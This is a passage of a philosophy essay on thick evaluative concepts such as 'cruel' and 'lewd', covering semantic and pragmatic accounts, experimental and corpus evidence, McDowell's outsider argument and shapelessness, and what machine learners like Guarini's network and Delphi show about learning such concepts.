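Felka and Franzén propose another test, adapted from the linguist Oswald Ducrot. "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" is a normal sentence, but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" is not. Both convey that the teacher is nice, but this is the main claim only in the first. So the verb "find" seems to need an evaluation in the main claim rather than in the background. "I find Mick lewd" and "I find him generous" sound fine, so the evaluation in thick terms seems to be part of the main claim. "I find Klaus a Kraut" sounds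 wrong, which suggests that the evaluation in slurs is not part of the main claim.

Some people accept "I find Mr Stette tall", so one might object that "find" requires only a vague word. Felka and Franzén reply that "I find him taller than Mr Bergman" is clearly bad, while "I find him nicer than Mr Bergman" is fine. They follow the linguist Christopher Kennedy in thinking "tall" is acceptable after "find" only when it means something like "too tall".

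They also object separately to the two accounts that place the evaluation in the background of a word's conventional meaning, as a conventional implicature or a presupposition. Conventional implicature is a poor model because no neutral word stands to "rude" or "noble" as "German" stands to "Kraut". A false presupposition normally leaves a sentence neither true nor false, as with "the king of France is bald". But "Mick is lewd" still seems to be true or false even if there is nothing bad about being sexually overt.

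Felka and Franzén don't discuss whether purely pragmatic accounts such as Väyrynen's are still defensible. Their test seems to count against his account too, because he also places the evaluation in the background. But Väyrynen allows that the evaluation can become the main point when somebody questions it, and perhaps saying "I find" has a similar effect.

### Experiments on cancelling evaluations

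All this evidence depends on whether certain sentences sound odd, and philosophers have mostly judged that for themselves. For *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round. Participants read sentences in which a speaker called Amy rude, for example, and then added "by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". They rated how far the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Each participant saw only one kind of sentence.

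| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An entailment ("this is a couch", but not furniture) | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term, applied to behaviour | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term, applied to character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term, applied to character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term, applied to behaviour | 5.98 |
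| A general conversational implicature ("some of the cookies", but perhaps all) | 3.04 |
| A conversational implicature that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

"Cruel" had the highest rating of the twelve thick terms, at 8.05 for behaviour, about the same as "couch", and "honest" had the lowest, at 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, whereas nobody is good because they are too cruel. But this would not explain why the gap also appears when the words describe a person's character, since honesty is presumably a good trait even if it sometimes leads to tactless remarks. They also suggest that people might be stricter about taking back criticism because it can damage someone's reputation.

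Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their results favour the Semantic View. The results rule out an ordinary conversational implicature, but presupposition, conventional implicature and the Not-At-Issue View also predict high ratings. Willemsen and Reuter attribute the conversational implicature view to Väyrynen, but he rejects that view because speakers can't cancel the evaluation directly. The experiment also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, such as "chaste" and "lewd", and the indirect sentences that cause the most trouble for the Semantic View.

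### Thick words in large collections of text

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for signs of evaluation in ordinary writing and speech. They wanted to separate evaluative words from words like "sunny", which have pleasant associations but don't express approval. Dictionaries that score words as positive or negative can't do this. One gives both "sunny" and "honest" a score of 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1.

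They guessed that "truly" and "really" often strengthen an evaluation, and counted how often each word came before 45 adjectives in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. "Truly" came before "courageous" 2.74 times per thousand uses, but before "sunny" only 0.17 times. "Very" showed no such pattern. After setting aside two extreme cases, "awful" and "disgusting", they used the combined frequencies to sort the other 43 adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative. This sorted 90.7% of them correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "evaluative".

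The method made only four mistakes, but one was classing "cruel" as non-evaluative. It also gave "lewd", which was not among the 45, only an 8% chance of being evaluative. The frequencies probably partly reflect habits of speech, since "truly disgusting" is a stock phrase and "truly rich" may only mean extremely rich. If the scores were a guide to meaning, "lewd" would support the pragmatic accounts, but so would "cruel", which did best in the cancellation experiment.

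Positive and negative associations alone are a poor guide to whether an adjective is evaluative. In *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, Baumgartner (2022) took 18,301 sentences from Reddit in which "and" joined two adjectives. He tried to predict whether one adjective was evaluative from how positive or negative the other was and whether the pair described something animate. His best model was right about 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common class.

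*Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in English, Dutch and Italian, between thick terms and descriptive terms that people rate as equally pleasant or unpleasant. The study used a cancellation task, a fill-in-the-blank task and word-association data. Thick terms still behaved differently from the descriptive terms. Unlike Willemsen and Reuter, the researchers found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, or between moral, aesthetic and epistemic ones. This is good evidence that thick words form a real class and are not just descriptions with pleasant or unpleasant associations. But a word could belong to that class because of its meaning or because of a very regular pattern of use.

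### From words to concepts

Further experiments could test whether most people accept the indirect sentences about Isolde and the carnival, and similar ones about cruelty. The results would help decide between accounts of the words, but would not directly show what people have in mind when they classify someone as chaste or cruel. Väyrynen notes that philosophers usually treat the meaning of a thick term as roughly the same as the concept it expresses, although concepts may be more fine-grained than word meanings. A nun who thinks of chastity as an ideal and a sociologist who thinks of it as a pattern of behaviour might find exactly the same sentences odd, because both know how other people use the word.

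Another argument for the Semantic View doesn't depend on odd sentences. Where the description doesn't settle which things a thick term applies to, an evaluation in the term's meaning could settle it, as in Elstein and Hurka's analyses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the meanings of non-evaluative words can also leave open what the words apply to. Whether one injury is more painful than another may depend on how we weigh the pain's intensity against its duration, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't settle how to weigh them.

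All these tests concern what Elstein and Hurka call the global evaluation, such as the praise in "courageous". On the Not-At-Issue View, a word's meaning can also contain embedded evaluations, so speakers who drop the praise may still need to evaluate people's goals before they can say who was courageous.

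## Could an outsider apply a thick concept correctly without grasping its evaluative point?

If people must evaluate things to apply a thick concept, someone who ignores the values behind it should eventually misapply it. Suppose an anthropologist records which acts the people of a village call cruel, such as a boy kicking a dog, some girls mocking a classmate's stammer, and a father locking his son in a dark cellar overnight for breaking a cup. She also records some painful acts that nobody calls cruel, such as a surgeon cutting open a man's leg to drain an abscess, two brothers teasing each other about their haircuts, and a mother sending her daughter to bed early for hitting a friend. The anthropologist is an extreme outsider, because she doesn't know what the villagers have against cruelty and doesn't try to find out.

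John McDowell discussed an outsider of this kind in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), and doubted that she could learn to sort new cases as the insiders do. He was arguing against non-cognitivists, who he thought divided every value judgement into two parts. On their account, the villagers detect a feature that an act has whatever anyone values, and they respond to it with an attitude such as disapproval. McDowell did not use the term "thick concept", but Williams and others turned his argument against Separability. Applied to "cruel", the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs roughly as follows:

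1. If "cruel" combines a condemnation with a separate non-evaluative description that fits all and only the cruel acts, then it is possible to master the extension of "cruel" without understanding the condemnation.
2. It is not possible to master the extension of "cruel" without understanding the condemnation.
3. Therefore, "cruel" does not combine a condemnation with a description of that kind.

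Mastering a word's extension means being able to apply the word correctly to new cases and to recognise one's own errors, so memorising the villagers' past verdicts isn't enough. If a nurse re-breaks a badly set arm so that it will heal straight, the anthropologist should predict that nobody will call this cruel. If the anthropologist has classified a practical joke as cruel and then learns that the victim helped to plan it, she should realise that she was wrong.

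The outsider doesn't have to disapprove of cruelty herself. As Blomberg (2007) points out in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, McDowell accepted that someone could predict how a community uses a word without sharing its attitude, but doubted that anyone could do so without even trying to make sense of that attitude. The outsider also doesn't have to explain why a given act is cruel. Kirchin thinks it would be unfair to demand this, because the question is how far she can get with no evaluative understanding. But he also insists that she may not do what real anthropologists do, such as imagining herself in the community's place or drawing on her own evaluative concepts, because she would then be turning herself into an insider.

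### Why the outsider might fail

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Margaret Little supports it with an example that Väyrynen discusses in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014). It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a person off a party guest list. Little thinks we can't say what these acts share, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

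Kirchin imagines a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder. Further details could reverse the verdict again, with no obvious stopping point. So a thick concept like kindness might "outrun" any non-evaluative list of the acts it covers.

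The force of these examples depends on what the anthropologist may record. If she may record people's aims as well as their movements, she can easily tell the surgeon from a torturer. Kirchin observes that people usually present the argument without saying which level of description they mean.

Cases of punishment are hard to classify even for an outsider who knows everyone's aims. The father and the mother both caused distress to teach a lesson, but a night in a dark cellar is far too harsh a punishment for breaking a cup. "Too harsh" looks evaluative. The anthropologist could instead record how much distress the villagers think a broken cup deserves, which is a fact about their opinions. But then she would be learning what they value, which McDowell's outsider doesn't do.

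Croom makes a similar point about courage in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (2010). Someone who slaps each baby in a room full of crying babies so that he can read may show strength and determination in the face of conflict, but he isn't courageous. Adding that a courageous act must not be too foolish would put an evaluation into the description. Croom takes such cases to count against non-cognitivism in general. They count against Hare's analysis, but Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage already includes such an evaluation and still divides the concept into distinct parts.

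Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as his main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He agreed with McDowell that nobody can use the word discerningly unless they can identify in imagination with an evaluative point of view. He also pointed out that it has different uses. A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher and needn't add that he is a bad one. But a historian can write that a ruler's cruelty provoked several rebellions, and this seems to be an ordinary causal explanation.

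Putnam's example of the historian shows that thick concepts can be used to describe and explain events as well as to judge them. An observer who never used "cruel" might therefore miss something about why people rebelled. However, a Separabilist can say that the rebels' suffering, together with their belief that the ruler had no good reason to inflict it, explains the rebellion just as well. The fact that one word is used for both purposes also doesn't show that its meaning has no parts, since "widow" is a single word that means both that a woman was married and that her spouse has died.

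### Rules and going on in the same way

McDowell thought that people resist premise 2 because of a prejudice about rules. They assume that if the villagers use "cruel" consistently, their usage must follow a pattern that any outsider could pick up. Otherwise, they think, the villagers would only be venting their feelings when they called things cruel. McDowell used Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following to undermine this assumption.

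Croom illustrates the problem with a pupil called Jones, who has so far added only numbers below 57. His answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the same results for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for everything else. We expect Jones to go on adding as we do because he has been trained in a practice, and people with such training tend to react alike. We can't justify that expectation by saying that a mechanism in his mind has picked out the right rule, since his answers fit countless other rules equally well. McDowell argued that if even arithmetic depends on shared reactions, we shouldn't reject the villagers' use of "cruel" as inconsistent just because it depends on shared concerns.

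This removes an objection to premise 2 but doesn't support it, because the considerations about Jones apply to every word and so can't show that evaluative words are especially hard for outsiders. Blomberg, following Gerald Lang, adds that these considerations may undermine premise 1. If past usage never settles how to apply a word to new cases, the anthropologist might fail to master "cruel" even if all cruel acts shared a non-evaluative feature.

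### Descriptive Equivalence and Shapelessness

Hare's analysis requires Descriptive Equivalence, the claim that every thick concept has an equivalent description that someone could understand without already having the concept. If the anthropologist had such a description of cruel acts, she could use it to sort new cases. So if premise 2 is true, Descriptive Equivalence is false.

Shapelessness is the claim that the things an evaluative concept covers share no unifying similarity that anyone could grasp in non-evaluative terms. The kick, the mockery and the night in the cellar would then all be cruel, but they would share no non-evaluative similarity that sets them apart from the surgery, the friendly teasing and the early bedtime. This would explain why the anthropologist fails, since there would be no non-evaluative pattern for her to find. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*,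 argues that shapelessness was McDowell's real point, and that he meant it to cover thin concepts such as "good" as well.

A concept can have a non-evaluative shape that people can discover only by investigation, as they discovered that water is H2O. Psychologists might find that all cruel acts arise from a single pattern of motives, and an anthropologist who knew the pattern could look for it in new cases. Our inability to define "cruel" in neutral words is therefore not enough to support Premise 2. A defense of the premise must also rule out non-evaluative similarities that investigation might reveal.

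Descriptive Equivalence and Shapelessness are also independent in less obvious ways. Cruel acts might share a non-evaluative similarity that is too complicated for any human to grasp. Nobody could then acquire the description, although "cruel" would still have a shape. Or there might be exactly forty kinds of cruel act with nothing non-evaluative in common. An outsider could then memorise the forty kinds and have a matching description of a concept with no shape.

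### What the argument refutes

Roberts tests the argument against four ways of analysing a thick concept into a thin evaluation and a description. Her example is "tactful", but the analyses can be adapted to "cruel". They say that an act is cruel if and only if:

- it has certain specified non-evaluative features and is bad because of them, and anything else with those features is bad too;
- it has certain specified features and is bad because of them, but whether they make an act bad depends on the context in a way that no set of rules could capture;
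- it has features of a specified type, which the analysis doesn't name, and those features make anything that has them bad;
- it has unnamed features of a specified type and is bad because of them, but these features have no non-evaluative shape across the various cruel acts.

The argument refutes only the first analysis, Hare's, which would give the anthropologist a description she could apply without evaluating anything. The second resembles a proposal by Blackburn about people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not say it of the singer Pavarotti, because they admire him too much, so knowing who is fat isn't enough to know whom they will sneer at. The third is one of Elstein and Hurka's patterns. Roberts notes that on this analysis some set of non-evaluative features does fit all the cruel acts, so an outsider could in principle find it. Defenders of this analysis must therefore take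 premise 2 to mean only that she is very unlikely to succeed. The last analysis accepts Shapelessness and still separates the badness from the description.

So even a sound argument would not refute most forms of Separability. Roberts concludes that Inseparabilists must also claim that thick concepts are evaluative in their own right, not because of any link to "good" or "bad". On this view, calling a remark tactful evaluates it but leaves open whether its tact makes it good in any way. This seems more believable for "tactful" than for "cruel", since most people in Willemsen and Reuter's experiment found it contradictory to call someone cruel and then take back the criticism.

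### A list of every possible cruel act

Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) argues that some matching description must exist. The argument starts from supervenience, the principle that there can be no evaluative difference without a non-evaluative one. If two possible worlds are alike in every non-evaluative respect, the same acts are cruel in both. Suppose we describe one cruel act, such as the boy's kick, and the whole of its world in complete non-evaluative detail. Any act that fits this description must also be cruel. If we did the same for every cruel act in every possible world and joined the descriptions with "or", we would have a non-evaluative description, perhaps infinitely long, that is true of all the cruel acts and of nothing else.

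McDowell accepted supervenience but denied that it would help an outsider. Supervenience guarantees some non-evaluative difference between mocking a stammer, which is cruel, and teasing a brother about his haircut, which isn't, but it doesn't guarantee any non-evaluative similarity between mocking a stammer and another cruel act, such as kicking a dog. However many cruel acts we listed, there might be no non-evaluative way to group just those acts together.

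Roberts answers that the features that make a particular act cruel may all be non-evaluative, but that cruelty is not the long list of such features. Her answer requires a theory of properties on which not every list joined by "or" picks out a real property. Jackson would disagree, because he holds that two predicates pick out the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible world. Roberts also explains why each entry in the list must describe a whole world. If thick concepts are shapeless, two kicks might be exactly alike in themselves, but differences in their circumstances might make only one of them cruel. She doubts that we have the vocabulary to describe a whole world completely in non-evaluative terms.

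If supervenience holds, Jackson's argument shows that a matching description exists in a weak sense. But it doesn't establish Descriptive Equivalence, because nobody could learn an infinite description, and anyone compiling it would already have to know which acts were cruel. The argument is a bigger problem for premise 1, since a description could fit all the cruel acts perfectly and still be useless to the anthropologist. Jackson and two colleagues argued separately that there is a usable pattern, based on how people learn moral words from a limited number of examples.

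Kirchin points out that premise 2 also depends on how many ways there are to be cruel. If there were only 20,005, a patient outsider could list them all. Someone who thinks no list could capture the concept therefore has to assume that there are infinitely many *kinds* of cruel act, not just infinitely many cruel acts. The only support Kirchin can find for this is examples like the chocolate, which persuade us only if we already suspect that no description will work. He thinks it begs the question to say that evaluative concepts are shapeless, or even that they probably are.

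Kirchin defends the weaker claim that thick concepts could be shapeless for all we will ever know. If people who use "kind" were following a non-evaluative pattern, they could never be sure they had found all of it, since a new case might always surprise them. Yet they are normally confident in calling things kind, and Kirchin thinks this is easier to understand if the pattern they follow is simply kindness. He admits that this argument is not decisive. People can also be confident without being able to describe what they are responding to. Most of us recognise a parent's voice on the telephone at once, but couldn't describe the pattern of sound.

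### Replies on behalf of non-cognitivists

Blomberg makes explicit an extra assumption on which McDowell's original argument against non-cognitivism depends. Many non-cognitivists want to say that the villagers apply a genuine concept when they call acts cruel, and can apply it consistently or inconsistently. McDowell assumed that non-cognitivists could say this only if "cruel" picked out a single natural kind of act.

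Hare accepted the assumption and rejected premise 2. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. This person can also predict when others will call someone with slightly different qualities kind. Blomberg replies that Hare takes for granted that the qualities are purely descriptive, which is what McDowell questioned. Blomberg also thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, who has to show that an outsider could master every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one counterexample.

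Blackburn and Gibbard reject the assumption instead. Blackburn thinks consistency in ethics requires only that when we react differently to two cases, we can point to some difference between them. A villager who condemns the girls but not the brothers can say that the girls humiliated someone and the brothers didn't. She doesn't need to find a feature that the girls' mockery shares with the kick and the cellar. Blomberg adds that a non-cognitivist could treat "funny" and "gross" as shapeless words that merely express reactions, and still hold that more important words such as "cruel" and "courageous" have a shape. He concludes that the argument is "remarkably weak" for one that philosophers invoke so often. Croom replies that Blomberg leaves out the discussion of rules, but that discussion doesn't show that Blackburn's looser standard is inadequate.

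Alexander Miller objects that McDowell confuses a word's meaning with its extension. As Kirchin reports it, non-cognitivists don't claim that we could find a neutral description of cruel acts just by reflecting on the word "cruel". They can leave the search to empirical research and moral argument, and no a priori argument can show that it will fail. Kirchin answers that McDowell's supporters need only claim that the search is likely to fail, judging by the cases we know. This is a fair answer to Miller, but it leaves McDowell's supporters with Kirchin's own worry about what makes failure likely.

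### Outrunning and context

Väyrynen grants for the sake of argument that we can't specify the extension of "cruel" without using the concept of cruelty, but he denies that this has anything to do with evaluation. We probably can't specify the extension of "painful" without using the concept of pain, and "painful" isn't an evaluative word. The same may be true of biologists' terms for bodily structures, since the same structure can develop despite changes in the underlying genes or cells. So "cruel" might be impossible to define in other terms even if its meaning contained no evaluation.

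He also argues that many apparent cases of Shapelessness arise because words apply to different things in different contexts. An old redwood and an old bumblebee are not the same age, but in a conversation about redwoods, the trees we call old are all above a certain age. "Selfish" may work the same way. If context settles how large a benefit to others someone must sacrifice for her own sake to count as selfish, everyone who passes that threshold has something non-evaluative in common.

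"Cruel" is harder because it depends on several things, including how much someone suffers, what the person causing the suffering wanted and whether the suffering did any good. Väyrynen suggests that context may also settle which considerations are relevant to a word and how much each counts, though he leaves open whether all evaluative words work like this. If "cruel" does, the villagers' verdicts about punishing children might follow a non-evaluative pattern. The anthropologist would still have to find out how much weight the villagers give to a child's fear and how much to the lesson. If she could do this just by watching which punishments they condemned, premise 2 would be false. But she might have to see why a child's fear matters to them, and then premise 2 could be true even if "cruel" had a non-evaluative shape in every context.

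## What does it show if a machine learns thick concepts from examples?

Children learn the word "cruel" from a limited number of cases, such as a kick or a nasty joke, and soon apply it to acts that nobody has discussed with them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that people could not learn moral words this way unless the acts those words cover had some pattern in common. If they are right, McDowell's outsider has a pattern to find, and a machine might find it too.

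### The learnability argument

Their target was moral particularism, the view that no set of principles linking non-moral features to moral verdicts could capture morality. As Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has mastered a moral word can apply it to new cases.
2. People have finite minds and learn the word from finitely many cases, so they can't have met all the others in advance.
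3. The best explanation of their success with new cases is that old and new cases share something, which the learners have picked up.
4. Therefore, the cases that a moral word covers have something in common.

What cruel acts have in common may be enormously complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games share no single feature and are related only by overlapping similarities. Suppose the first and second games share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share yet another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that each of the four games still has at least one of the three features, which they count as something in common. Likewise, every cruel act might have at least one of a long list of features involving pain, fear and humiliation.

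They also stress how closely moral verdicts follow descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. They argue that if the acts we call right were "a mess" at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently. But the example shows only that a change of verdict requires a change in the facts, which McDowell accepted.

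Tsu collects several replies to the learnability argument. Jay Garfield argued that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, yet nobody has stated such a pattern even for the concept of a game. This reply is much less convincing now that neural networks routinely learn patterns nobody can state.

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts that we may learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must share a similarity that only believers in principles can accept. Tsu reports that Dancy drew on Eleanor Rosch's psychological work on prototypes. Rosch's subjects recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds, which suggests that people learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. Someone might similarly learn "cruel" from typical cases, such as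 torturing an animal, and judge other acts by how closely they resemble these. However, resemblance to a typical case is itself a pattern. If the features that count towards it are non-evaluative, an outsider could measure the resemblance as well as anyone.

John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that learners pick up rules of thumb with exceptions. For example, they learn that birds fly but penguins don't, and that deliberately hurting someone is cruel but surgery isn't. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but it doesn't settle whether an outsider could tell when an exception applies, which the anthropologist had trouble doing.

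Tsu's last reply, which draws on McDowell's remarks on rules, is that the pattern may be in the people who use the word rather than in the acts. Tsu imagines an elderly Chinese man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such dances and see what they have in common, yet have no idea why the locals regard them as acts of filial piety. To apply the term to new cases, he would have to learn to see the dances as the locals do. McDowell needs only the possibility that acts of piety lack a common pattern, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that there must be one.

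Human learners can't settle this dispute, because everyone who learns to use "cruel" well also has human feelings about pain and humiliation. A machine doesn't start with those feelings, so its success in learning the word might be better evidence.

### Guarini's moral case classifier

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini investigated this with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. The version he described in 2013 had 8 input units, 24 hidden units, and one output unit. Another 24 units held copies of the hidden units' values, which gave the network a kind of working memory.

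Guarini fed each case to the network one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, and further phrases gave motives and consequences from a list of fourteen. The correct output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. He used 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing.

Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were alike, but it arranged them by similarity as it learned to classify them. When he analysed the hidden units, the permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main dimension of variation. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

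Cases of killing someone to escape an imposed burden were harder to interpret. The network classified them as impermissible, but by Guarini's measure one such case was closer to the permissible cases in the hidden units. He suggests that killing counted against the act and freedom from the burden counted in its favour, and that the balance between them changed between the hidden units and the output. On this reading, the network had learned something like weak principles, in which each consideration always counted in the same direction but not always by the same amount. Guarini had already questioned Dancy's particularism on logical and empirical grounds in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), and these results gave particularism little support.

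Guarini's results don't help much with McDowell's outsider either. Guarini chose the motives and consequences, so the network didn't have to learn which features of a situation mattered. Some of his phrases, such as "innocents" and "imposed burden", are arguably already evaluative. The network was also trained to apply "permissible", which is a thin concept.

### The Delphi experiment

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans working online. The resulting system, Delphi, takes a short description and returns a verdict.

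Many of Delphi's verdicts use thick terms. Its answer for driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence was "it is irresponsible", and for driving the friend there in the morning it was "it is considerate". Delphi rated throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meat ball as rude. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

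Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without being given any examples. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. When the context changed, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's judgements, and the size of the change also matched 74.5% of the time.

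These scores cover moral verdicts of every kind, so they don't show how often "rude" or "considerate" was the right word. A test on virtues and vices, part of a set of tasks called ETHICS, comes closer to measuring this. In it, a model judges whether a word for a character trait fits what someone does in a short scenario. After 100 training examples, Delphi scored higher on a set of 956 test items than either of the two language models its developers had built it from.

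Delphi also made some strange mistakes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes an early public version that called it "wasteful" to spend $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children, but okay to spend $15 million. Someone who understood why waste is bad would hardly put the limit there, though Delphi may have been poor at judging large numbers. The later version called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. We would expect this second mistake from a system that had learned mainly from Americans.

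### Value-laden categories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains differently why such boundaries are hard to learn. He calls a category *value-laden* if an agent couldn't reliably identify what belongs to it without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. His example is an AI system that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. A 5% rise in the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone probably isn't important, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably changes her moods probably is. The system might predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to identify which one matters to us.

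We can state this idea in terms of program length. Let K(C | B) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that, given information B, decides whether something belongs to category C. Let "facts" be a good vocabulary for describing and predicting the non-evaluative world, and let "values" be a specification of what people care about. For a value-laden category, K(C | facts) is large and K(C | facts, values) is small. "Important side effect" seems simple to us because we already have the values and need only the short program.

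The two lengths are related. Someone who has only the facts can always write out the values first and then define C in terms of them, so, ignoring a small correction,

K(C | facts) ≤ K(values | facts) + K(C | facts, values).

A learner with many value-laden categories to master would also need far fewer bits if it specified the values only once. Suppose, for illustration, that the values take a million bits and each category takes another thousand. A hundred categories would take up to 100.1 million bits if learned separately, but only 1.1 million if they all used the same specification. There is therefore some reason for a system that has to predict how people use "cruel", "rude", "generous" and "wasteful" to represent what people care about, even if that is not an explicit goal of its training.

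This idea falls between Jackson's position and McDowell's. If human values can be specified in a finite program, there is a non-evaluative description of the acts that people would call cruel, as Jackson would expect. But the description may be useless to anyone who hasn't worked out what people care about, as McDowell would expect. A machine that has worked this out need not endorse those values.

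Value-laden categories are especially hard to extend to unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who teach a system the category "person" from examples but never include a cryonically suspended brain, which is frozen in the hope of reviving its owner later. By many physical measures this brain is more like a rock than a living woman, so the simplest category that fits the training examples will probably exclude it. Yudkowsky thinks we should presume it is a person until we know otherwise. Some people would disagree, but they would have to argue about death, identity and the chance of revival, none of which mattered in the training cases. A system could classify every ordinary case correctly without learning anything about how to settle this one.

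He therefore suggests avoiding value-laden categories where possible. "Any side effect" covers more than "important side effect" but may be much shorter to state in factual terms. The system could then minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with a human operator.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has replied to a similar argument about "dangerous" and "large" effects. He agrees that any realistic safe system will contain some information about human values, but considers this a weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of it, and he thinks it would be very hard to keep out. A system also doesn't need to know all of human values in advance. It could ask the people it works for in unfamiliar situations, as a well-motivated assistant would. This is a good answer to the worry that programmers would have to write the values out by hand. But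 an assistant also has to recognise which choices are worth asking about, and that category is value-laden too.

Delphi's training gives Shah some support. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than two thousand, it reached 86.9% accuracy. We would expect this if the underlying language model had learned much of what people care about from ordinary text, so that the examples had to supply only the short program. But some test items may also have been easy to get right without much knowledge of values.

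### Why success would not refute Shapelessness

Suppose a later system sorted cruel acts from others without mistakes. If Shapelessness is true, cruel acts have no non-evaluative similarity in common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any similarities an outsider used to get from old cases to new ones would then have to be evaluative. The system's success would therefore count against Shapelessness only if the system had relied on non-evaluative similarities. It might instead have developed an internal feature that stood for something like "suffering that nobody had a good reason to cause", and used that to recognise cruelty.

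The fact that we can describe a process in neutral terms doesn't show that whoever carries it out can do without an evaluative point of view. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a villager's brain without mentioning values while the villager decides that the night in the cellar was cruel and the early bedtime was not, but the villager would still be weighing a boy's fear against a broken cup. This is a problem for the argument that a trained model is only a long calculation, which someone could in principle carry out on paper without evaluating anything, and so would be the neutral description that Descriptive Equivalence promises if it gave the right answer in every case. It also isn't obvious that getting a yes from this calculation is a similarity between the acts themselves.

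Systems like Delphi are also poor stand-ins for McDowell's outsider, because the text they learn from is already full of thick terms. The situations in Delphi's training data include ostracising a new coworker and sisters who belittle their gay brother. Whoever wrote "ostracising" had already judged that the coworker was being shut out and hadn't simply missed a lunch. Before seeing any of these examples, the underlying language model had also learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing, in which people complain, apologise and make excuses. It was more like an anthropologist who had spent years reading the villagers' novels, sermons and letters than one who had only a list of their verdicts.

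The blogger apxhard goes further in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, arguing that every sentence expresses values because something selected its words over all the others. But apxhard counts anything that turns many possibilities into one outcome as a value system, which would include a roulette wheel. And although somebody chose every word of both a railway timetable and a novel, the timetable contains far less information about cruelty.

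### A fairer test

A fairer test would use a network that had never learned from human writing. Experimenters could give it video or neutral records of events in the village, including people's movements, injuries and heart rates. They would use a meaningless symbol to mark the acts that villagers call cruel, and leave out any scolding, apologies or punishments that followed, since these would reveal what the villagers care about. The choice of events to record can also reflect human concerns, so the data should include long stretches in which nothing notable happens.

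McDowell's argument is easier to defend if the outsider may record only bodily movements, so researchers testing it should train one network with information about people's aims and beliefs and another without it.

The test cases should differ in kind from the training cases. Delphi's main test used items from the same collections as its training data, so a good score didn't require it to go far beyond what it had seen. In the village, a network might train on examples of violence and mockery and then be tested on a case where classmates leave a child off a party guest list. Other test cases could be nearly identical pairs, such as a practical joke on an unsuspecting victim and the same joke on someone who helped plan it.

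Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The same network could learn a complicated non-evaluative word, such as "game", to check whether evaluative words are especially hard to learn. Another network could learn "cruel" with extra information about what the villagers care about. If that information greatly reduced the number of examples needed for "cruel" but made little difference for "game", this would be good evidence that "cruel" is value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense.

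If the network without the extra information failed on new kinds of cruelty, the cause might be Shapelessness, too little data, or too small a network. If it succeeded, it might have found a non-evaluative similarity between cruel acts or learned from the marks alone what the villagers care about. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal representations as well as its answers to decide between these explanations.

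## Can someone understand a thick concept without sharing its values?

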